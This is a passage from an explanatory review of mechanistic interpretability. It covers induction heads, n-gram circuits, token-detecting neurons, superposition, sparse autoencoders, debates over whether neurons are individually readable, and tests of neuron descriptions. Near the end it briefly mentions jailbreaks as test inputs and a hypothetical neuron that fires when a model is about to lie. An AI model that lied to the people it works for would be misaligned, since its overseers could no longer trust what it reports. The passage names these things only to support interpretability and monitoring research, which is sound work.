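| 6 | Vera | "the token before this was and" | no |

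In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "Vera" and keys from what the previous-token head added. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, where the previous token was "Vera". The head attends to that position, and its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit of "Lund".

A one-layer model can't do this in general, because its key at position 2 contains "Lund" but not the token before it. It could attend from "Vera" to "Lund" only if training had already made the two a plausible pair.

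Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. From the second repetition on, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the current token in the previous repetition. The QK and OV circuits of these heads also had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the QK circuit matches identical tokens and the OV circuit copies them.

### Why induction is not a training-data n-gram

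The random-token test also shows how induction differs from the n-gram rules in the previous section. Those rules rely on counts from the training data, which don't help with a random sequence. An induction head learns its procedure in training but takes its prediction from the prompt, so it can complete "Vera Lund" even if that pair never occurred in the training data.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction with the name "Michael", which could be followed by "Jordan", "Jackson" or "Faraday". An induction head doesn't need a stored association with any of these surnames, because it copies the one that followed "Michael" earlier in the text. Nguyen's rules can't express this general procedure, because they can't require two positions to hold the same token without specifying which token.

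A simple induction head copies one earlier continuation, but a model can also combine several. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the one before it. Every sequence used a new random set of probabilities, so the model had to estimate bigram statistics from the sequence itself and could not rely on counts stored in its weights.

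With k possible tokens, the best estimate of the probability that j follows i is close to

(times j has followed i so far + 1) / (times anything has followed i so far + k)

Suppose the sequence so far is "a b a a b a", with a and b the only possible tokens. After "a", the next token has been "b" twice and "a" once, so the estimate is 3/5 for "b" and 2/5 for "a". A unigram strategy, which only counts how often each token occurs, would favour "a" because four of the six tokens are "a".

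Two-layer models with no MLPs went through three stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then stayed very close to the unigram strategy for a long time, and finally switched to bigram statistics as their loss dropped sharply. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. This is the induction mechanism with an average over all the matches. One-layer models never reached the bigram solution.

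The unigram stage seems to delay learning of the bigram solution more than help it. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that unigram counts carried no information, the models learned the bigram solution much faster. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that the switch is sudden because the first layer gets a useful training signal only once the second layer is partly in place. When each token in the task depended on the two before it, models with three heads per layer went through unigram and bigram stages before they learned the trigram solution, while models with one head per layer did no better than the bigram solution.

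Belrose et al. and Nguyen found a similar order in language models, but here the counts come from the prompt instead of the training data.

### Do ordinary language models work this way?

Induction heads also exist in ordinary language models, where they work together with other components. Barez and colleagues report that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs, but still works by matching an earlier sequence and retrieving what followed it.

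*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) looked for induction heads in eight small open models. Each had at least one head that attended to the right token on repeated sequences, with scores from 0.87 to 0.98, against about 0.01 for a random head. Ablating the top head made the models worse at copying, but ablating the MLP in the same layer hurt copying about as much or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. So an account that mentions only attention heads probably leaves out something that copying depends on.

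A larger model also seems to rely less exclusively on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on sequences they had to learn from the prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect in any of these models. This control matters because a head can show an induction head's attention pattern without contributing much. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) similarly finds that ablating the top 2% of heads by induction score in each layer harms in-context learning more than ablating random heads.

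Changing a model's architecture can change which parts produce a behaviour. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with an added component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, they repeat random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size, but they have only 4 induction heads when measured on 128-token sequences, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Someone who saw only the outputs might reasonably guess that the models that copy better have more induction heads.

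Ordinary models also reproduce bigram statistics from the training data differently from Elhage's smallest model, which has no layers. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) studied trained Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters. They left the embedding and normalisation weights unchanged and searched the rest for a small set that makes bigram predictions when all the others are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough regardless of the model's size. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the weights gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with bigram predictions. Most of the selected weights were in MLPs, with the largest share in the first layer's MLP.

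A search like this can find a function that the model doesn't use. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high bigram correlations in untrained models, especially after giving them the embeddings of trained ones. Their ablations are better evidence that trained models use the bigram subnetwork. Removing it from a trained model made the model repeat a single frequent token, whereas removing a random set of weights of the same size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

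Designers can also build a literal n-gram table into a transformer, in which case we know from the design that the model looks up n-grams. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) presents Engram, a module that converts the last few tokens into an address in a large table and retrieves the vector stored there. A gate adjusts how much of that vector enters the residual stream. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), DeepSeek proposed Engram so that models would not waste computation on simple vocabulary matching.

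### What transformers can represent and what they learn

Mathematical proofs can settle whether a transformer could implement an n-gram model at all. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every string exactly the same probability. They construct it in several ways:

| Attention | Layers | Heads per layer | How it collects the last n − 1 tokens |
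|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | n − 1 | Each head attends to a different one of the positions |
| Hard | n − 1 | 1 | Each layer passes information forward by one position |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | One head packs all the tokens into a single vector, which a more complex function then decodes |
| Sparse | 1 | n − 1 | Each head attends to a different one of the positions |

Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally between ties. Sparse attention can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, and the theorems don't cover it.

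For a trigram model, the first construction uses one head to retrieve the last token and another to retrieve the token before it. An MLP neuron for the pair "the tired" then adds 1 if the earlier token is "the" and 1 if the later one is "tired", subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. Its activation is therefore 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. With one neuron for each possible pair, the final matrix simply maps the active neuron to the next-token probabilities for its pair.

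This is an existence proof, and Svete and Cotterell state that trained models may not use these mechanisms. The first two constructions need one dimension for every possible history. A trigram model with a 50,000-token vocabulary would need 2.5 billion dimensions, while real residual streams have at most tens of thousands. Even if suitable weights exist, training may never find them.

Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, tested this by training transformers on text from randomly generated n-gram models. In some, every history had its own arbitrary next-token probabilities. In others, shared parameters gave similar histories similar next-token probabilities. They measured error as the KL divergence between the learned distribution and the true one, which is zero when the two are identical.

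For arbitrary 6-gram models with 16 possible tokens, the transformers' error was 86, compared with 50 for the best classical counting method. The transformers did better when the problem was large and similar histories had similar next-token probabilities. With 12-grams and 256 tokens, their error was 34, compared with 90 for the counting methods. Transformers are thus worse than counting at learning arbitrary n-gram tables, even though they can in theory represent them. Similar contexts in natural language share many regularities, so a transformer that matches n-gram statistics on real text has probably learned something more compact than a list of counts.

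Svete and Cotterell's proofs also cast doubt on how much we can learn from studying single components. If a transformer can implement the same n-gram model with several heads, several layers or a single head, then no particular attention pattern is a reliable sign of that model.

### Neurons that detect tokens and phrases

Some real neurons look a little like the pair detectors in the construction. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, Meta's family of public models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, all in the first half of the network. Together they covered more than 10,000 tokens, often variants of one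 word such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

Many of these neurons act like a bigram table. For example, one that responds to "weather" raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions". But more than 80% of the token detectors also lower the logits of the tokens that activate them, as the "weather" neuron does. Voita and colleagues think this removes the current token from the residual stream to make room for the prediction of the next one. They also found neurons that detect trigrams, and the number of trigrams with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters.

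In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from phrases instead of neurons. For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", they searched Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for neurons that respond to the term but not to either of its words in other pairs. They found many that seemed almost perfect, but on a wider range of text these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron active on "prime factors" was also active on "International Coven". Adding up the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

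The two results are compatible. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, which can form vastly more phrases, so a model has enough neurons to dedicate one to some tokens but not to every phrase. Sharing neurons between phrases also causes relatively little interference, because only one phrase of a given length can end at any position. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence of superposition (see the next section).

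Later work treats token detection as only part of what neurons do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines the neurons involved in choosing between "have" and "has" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". Some of these neurons track whether a noun is singular or plural, and one is active before forms of "be" in several languages. Another is labelled "presence of the token 'podem'", which is Portuguese for "they can", yet it is among the most active neurons on the English noun. Perhaps it responds to plurals more generally and the label is too narrow. If so, a neuron that looks like a token detector on one set of texts may be responding to a grammatical feature on another.

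### From a good fit to a claim about the internals

An n-gram fit can support a modest conclusion about a model's internals. If a rule depends on a token three places back, and changing that token changes the prediction as the rule implies, then attention must be carrying information about the token to the final position.

The fit doesn't show whether the counts come from the training data or the prompt, but a prompt for which the two predict different next words can help. If a text mentions "Barack Lund" several times and then stops after "Barack", the training data predict "Obama" and the prompt predicts "Lund". The answer "Lund" would be evidence that the model copies from the prompt, but not that a particular set of induction heads does the copying. Finding out which parts do it requires ablating or patching them and comparing the effect with that of doing the same to similar parts elsewhere.

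A poor fit is equally weak evidence that a model has no n-gram mechanism. The predictions of the billion-parameter Pythia model that Chang and Bergen studied correlate with those of a bigram model at only 0.63, but they get much worse when the model's bigram subnetwork is removed. The subnetwork's match to bigrams also peaked more than two thousand training steps after the full model's did. By then the rest of the network was already modifying the subnetwork's predictions, so the full model's outputs had become less like bigrams while the subnetwork was still improving.

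## Can single neurons be understood one at a time?

Among the neurons in the previous section, the "weather" neuron is easy to describe, but it is hard to think of a description that covers both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which activate the same neuron in Pythia.

By 2023 most interpretability researchers thought that neurons like the one in Pythia were typical, and many had turned to other units of analysis. Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued that it was wrong in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. Two technical studies reached similar conclusions that November.

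### The arithmetic of a gated neuron

The neurons described so far compare the residual stream with one input vector. Most current models use a gated design instead. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common version is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use. Gemma 2 uses a variant with a different nonlinear function (*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, 2026).

A SwiGLU neuron reads the stream x with two vectors, a gate vector g and an up vector u. It writes to the stream with an output vector w:

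activation a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

amount added to the stream = a × w

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive. When z is negative, it stays between about −0.28 and 0. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron activates strongly, and the up vector determines the sign of its activation.

| g · x | SiLU(g · x) | u · x | Activation | Effect on the stream |
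|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | Strong push along w |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | Strong push against w |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 | Almost none |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 | Almost none |

The second row has no counterpart in older models, whose nonlinear functions keep activations from falling far below zero. A gated neuron can have large activations of either sign. The texts that make it positive may be unrelated to the texts that make it negative, so pooling them makes the neuron harder to understand. Cammarata therefore treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for each sign, and describes them separately.

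As in older models, the output vector w is the same on every input, so the neuron can only add some multiple of w.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In a famous example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The standard explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, a network can represent five features with two neurons by giving each feature a direction in the plane of the two activations, 72 degrees from its neighbours. To detect a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero.

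If only feature 1 is active, its own dot product is 1 and its neighbours' are 0.309, so only the detector for feature 1 turns on. If features 1 and 3 are active together, they mostly cancel, because their directions have a dot product of −0.81. Both detectors stay at zero, and the detector for feature 2, which lies between them, turns on by mistake. The scheme works only if features rarely occur together.

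If a network represents five features as directions in the space of two neurons' activations, the directions can't all line up with the two axes, so each neuron is active for several features. If superposition is the cause, looking for a common theme among a neuron's features is pointless, because the network could have grouped them in many other equally good ways. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a tiny network 400 features to remember with only 30 neurons, to see whether it would use a scheme like this.

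Attempts to describe neurons in real language models went badly. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023), a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, automated the work. GPT-4 was given passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the explanation, predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

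*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A human rater scored neurons on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Neither result shows that the neurons themselves caused the failure. In the OpenAI project, a neuron could also score low because GPT-4 explained or simulated it poorly. Anthropic's model had so few neurons for English, code and Korean that it may have been an unusually hard case. At the time, though, both results fitted what superposition predicts.

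### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is meant to undo the overlap. It is a second network that learns to copy the model's activations through a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero. For an activation vector x it computes

f = ReLU(W(enc) (x − b(dec)) + b(enc))

x̂ = W(dec) f + b(dec)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

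|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f(i)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises the total activation, which keeps most of the f(i) at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each nonzero f(i) is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W(dec) is that feature's direction. Researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 512 neurons of its small model and extracted about 4,000 features. The median score on the interpretability rubric was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Over the next two years, SAEs became the field's main tool, and their faults became better known.

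The SAE's copy x̂ is never exact, and its features don't explain the difference, called the reconstruction error. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

A larger SAE breaks features into finer ones, which is called feature splitting. In Anthropic's small model, one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three in a larger SAE, including one that fired more on digits and one that fired more on letters. The list of features therefore depends on the SAE size the researcher chooses.

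Chanin and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on certain words that do, such as "short", a problem called absorption. The training objective encourages this because it includes a penalty of λ times the total activation strength. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. With one feature for each, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature of length 1 that points halfway between them can produce the same vector at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "short" feature that also represents "starts with S", and the general feature no longer activates on that word.

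In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. This is possible because text itself has structure, and a random network still gives different tokens different vectors. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "span" or "nature" even though the network has learned nothing.

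A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* plays this result down because researchers had trained SAEs on random weights before. Anthropic did so in 2023 and found many single-token features but no others that made sense. The commenter is right that the result doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless. But it does show that a good description score is evidence of learned structure only if an untrained network scores worse, and this applies to neurons as much as to SAE features.

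*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are already as sparse a basis as SAE features. This removed one reason for training an SAE, whose features were supposed to make up for these faults by being sparser than neurons, so that a few would account for each activation vector.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata's argument begins with the image models that made polysemanticity famous. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the journalist 高 (2026) recounts how Cammarata re-examined the cat and car neuron. Researchers used to study such neurons by generating images that activated them as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1's training data contain many cats and dogs, these images tended to include whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what suppresses the neuron. They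 concluded that it detects V shapes, such as a fox's face, a jet of flame and the front of a car, and that round things suppress it.

A sufficiently abstract description can fit almost any collection of pictures after the fact. Nguyen's search for the closest n-gram rule had the same weakness. It helps to look at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it, because the description then has to account for both. A stricter test would be to fix the description first and then try V shapes that look nothing like the earlier ones.

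Researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. After Cammarata added later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. On this account, the original network's late layers were hard to interpret because they had learned badly.

According to 高, Cammarata tested superposition more directly by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, the 10 neurons should have responded to mixes of unrelated features. Instead, each one was interpretable and detected a broader category. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

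This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures, but curves may not be features we should expect to find in superposition. As the five-feature example shows, overlap causes little interference only when features rarely occur together, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. Superposition is more likely among rare facts about particular people and places, and language models contain many of these.

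Cammarata did look at language models too. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a public model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that:

- about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots close to it
- about 7% have two jobs that are related
- the remaining 2 to 4% still lack an explanation.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the sound "iy", then "diy" as training went on, and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth from one thing to a neighbouring thing "recursive generalization" and thinks it causes most of the remaining polysemanticity. Someone who had not watched the neuron develop would probably list "iy" and "do it yourself" as two unrelated jobs.

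The two ways of counting suit different aims. How a grouping arose matters for learning why the network groups things as it does, and a chain of sensible steps is much more useful for that than an arbitrary jumble. But when the aim is to tell from a neuron's activation what is in the text, a neuron that responds to both a vowel sound and home improvement is ambiguous, however it came to respond to both.

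The results also depend on the cut-off for weak activations. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to him. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, though from small samples. A neuron can also seem more mixed than it is. Cammarata's tool listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often fires when "boat" is about to come next.

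Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and discourages readers from relying on any single score. Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay matters, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. One called it a major moment in the history of science, while three had doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update on the big picture. Hilton's remark is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, since knowing each neuron's main function is much less than knowing how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear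 how much combinations of neurons matter.

### How many neurons does the model use?

In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert runs on every token.

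Their first test was whether the model depends on a few neurons or all of them. At each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts (320 of 4,096 in each layer) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

A 2.9% rise in loss looks larger when converted to training compute. In an early scaling law from OpenAI, loss is inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.05. If that held here, the rise would be like training the model with a little over half the compute. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute something, even if each one matters very little.

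The percentage is also specific to one model and one way of counting. The research group inneratom-ai points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If its neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. (A shared expert of 512 neurons would fit these numbers, since 832 out of 4,608 is 18%.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%.

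inneratom-ai then turned the test around. They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. These are the results for ordinary models without experts:

| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
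| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. Even 21.5% is nearly three times the figure Tigges and colleagues report.

These results don't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable, because inneratom-ai did not test any descriptions, but plans to test the 90% figure next. The results do limit how useful readable neurons are. If the largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons to predict one token, a person could not read a description of each, even if every description were perfect. Most of those neurons probably do general work that has little to do with the question being studied, and circuit analysis is meant to pick out the few that matter.

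The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron in an expert is active only on the tokens the router sends there. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, grouped the same tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from grouping the tokens. The effect may be weaker in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which inneratom-ai has not tested, because its choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

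### Can a description predict when a neuron fires?

Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the argument about what counts as one concept by asking what a neuron does in the network. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons use its output. They group activations with similar causes and uses into "modes". They find that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the vast majority of their effect.

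Labels for neurons in the second category can mislead. One of the paper's examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The tornado mode contributes almost nothing on average over a large body of text, but it may be the only mode that matters in a story about a tornado. A user who relied on the label "Colorado" there would draw the wrong conclusion. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

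AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A good description should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict its behaviour, and Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways whether the descriptions did so.

| Test | What a model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Judges whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
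| Simulation | Predicts strong activations token by token, so that they can stand in for the real ones | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Input synthesis | Writes text meant to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The detection result is the least informative, because random text is an easy comparison. Few random passages mention any American state, so a judge could pick out the Colorado neuron's passages even with a description that is too broad, such as "places in the western United States". Passages about Utah or Wyoming would make a much harder comparison.

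A judge with 95% accuracy can also make very poor predictions in practice. Suppose the neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires strongly, but it would also flag about 5,000 others, so fewer than one in fifty of its flags would be right.

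*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a similar test, with less encouraging results for ordinary neurons. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from the contexts that activated the neuron most strongly, then used the description to sort ten new active examples from ten silent ones. The paper's main model, which allows only the strongest neurons to be active at each token, scored 0.866. This was 43% better than an ordinary model with the same loss, which must therefore have scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

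The gap between 0.61 and 0.95 probably has several causes. Goodfire's agents could run experiments on a neuron, whereas GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had only a list of examples. The networks also differ, and *Sparse Transformer* shows that a change in architecture can greatly affect how readable neurons are. Claims that neurons are "already clean" are therefore hard to assess without knowing which network was studied and which tool described its neurons.

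Simulation is a better test, since a vague description won't say which tokens activate the neuron or how strongly. Tigges and colleagues ablate the neuron, which makes the model slightly worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. The score is

recovery = (damage that the simulated activations repair) / (largest amount of damage that could be repaired)

The score is a percentage of the repairable damage. If at most 80% of the damage were repairable, for example, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation repaired 58% of the total. The score also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and that descriptions of the neurons are most precise there too. Restricting the test to those ranges is reasonable if the purpose is to capture what a neuron mainly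 does, but a full account of its behaviour would have to include weak activations that matter only in large numbers.

Input synthesis is the most striking of the three. An agent that can write a text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens must have learned something about what the neuron responds to. But an agent given the description "Colorado" could presumably do this without knowing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. The test shows that the description is right about one trigger, but not whether there are others.

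### Which texts were the descriptions tested on?

All of these results depend on the text the researchers used. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. The ten Wikipedia passages that activate it most may share an obvious theme, while the top ten from another collection share a different one. Gurnee and colleagues encountered the same problem with their apparently perfect phrase detectors.

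testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, applies this point to the Goodfire studies. Much of the original reason for studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has seen before. A description that works on ordinary documents may be of little help there. The post suggests trying several other types of text:

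- patterns that the model must learn from the prompt
- random words
- strings known to trigger strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

testingthewaters also proposes a minimum standard, which is that an explanation of the model's behaviour should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. This is a sensible bar, and a Colorado neuron that fires on the word "Colorado" doesn't clear it. A neuron that fired when the model was about to lie would.

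Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, come closer to a practical test. They chose neurons in open models using descriptions of what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions are accurate enough to pick out useful neurons without any training, though a trained classifier is probably the better choice when labelled examples are available.

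### Unrelated triggers, one effect

The arguments so far are mostly about what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap also look at what a neuron does once it has fired. They interpret each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a method that translates vectors inside the model into tokens.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks clearly polysemantic. But it makes "John" more likely on both prompts, which fits because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's.

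On both prompts, the neuron's gate is open and the product with the up vector is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. The direction that means "John" is therefore −w. If the activation were −4 on the password prompt and −3 on the Gospel prompt, the neuron would add −4w and −3w, which have the same direction and differ only in size. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

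A neuron could still be hard to interpret if its output vector combined two unrelated concepts, say "John" and "volcano". It would add both whenever it fired, and later layers would have to ignore one of them. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This 1% isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's estimates, because Cammarata counts how many jobs each neuron pole has, while Shone and Dunlap check whether the output in each sampled case is a mixture. The "John" neuron could count as having two jobs in a study of inputs and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test easily.

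The 1% figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients from some token positions corrupt the J-lens's average, and they propose an improved version. A method that translates vectors into tokens may also miss effects that tokens don't naturally express, such as a signal that controls which positions a later attention head attends to. Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap test their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

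Knowing a neuron's one readable effect is useful, but it doesn't explain why the neuron fired. A researcher who sees the "John" neuron fire knows which way it pushes the model's output. To learn whether it fired because of passwords or scripture, they would have to look at what opened its gate, or at the prompt.

By moving outputs between layers, Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would require a new dictionary for each one. If Shone and Dunlap are right, a description of an output vector from layer 10 should mostly hold in layer 20.

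### Is there still a role for superposition?

If most neurons are readable, it is not obvious how a model can know more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests part of an answer. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which confirms the old observation that facts are spread across many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model could store the name of the password cracker John the Ripper by combining neurons for passwords, hacking tools and "John", each of which also helps store many other facts. There are far more combinations than neurons, so no neuron needs to represent an arbitrary mixture of concepts.

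Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that superposition is real but occurs mainly in the residual stream. One reason is that every overlap adds noise, and overlap everywhere would add too much. The work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the gain. Another reason is that the stream is much more crowded. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), all writing to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap is unavoidable.

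Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire that splits a model's MLPs into subcomponents. It finds fewer active subcomponents than there are neurons, but a network that packed several functions into each neuron should have more subcomponents than neurons. This suggests that the model doesn't pack its neurons this way, assuming the method finds all the subcomponents.

The best evidence against understanding neurons one at a time comes from Gurnee and colleagues' neurons in Pythia, which respond to phrases that are hard to see as related, such as "prime factors" and "International Coven". But Pythia's neurons have no gates, and the search looked only at which phrases activate a neuron. Nobody seems to have checked whether each of these neurons' output vectors has a single readable effect, as the "John" neuron's does.

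## How does a circuit explain a behaviour, and what should its parts be?

A circuit attempts to explain a behaviour by identifying the parts of the model that made the difference and describing how they affect one another. For example, an explanation of why a model wrote "have" and not "has" doesn't need to describe every neuron that was active.

### Nodes, edges and pairs of prompts

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's computation. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads, whole MLPs, neurons or learned features, and its edges show which nodes affect which others. All components share the residual stream, so almost any node could affect almost any later one. The difficulty is finding the few edges that matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, because it may matter at one position and not at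 the other.

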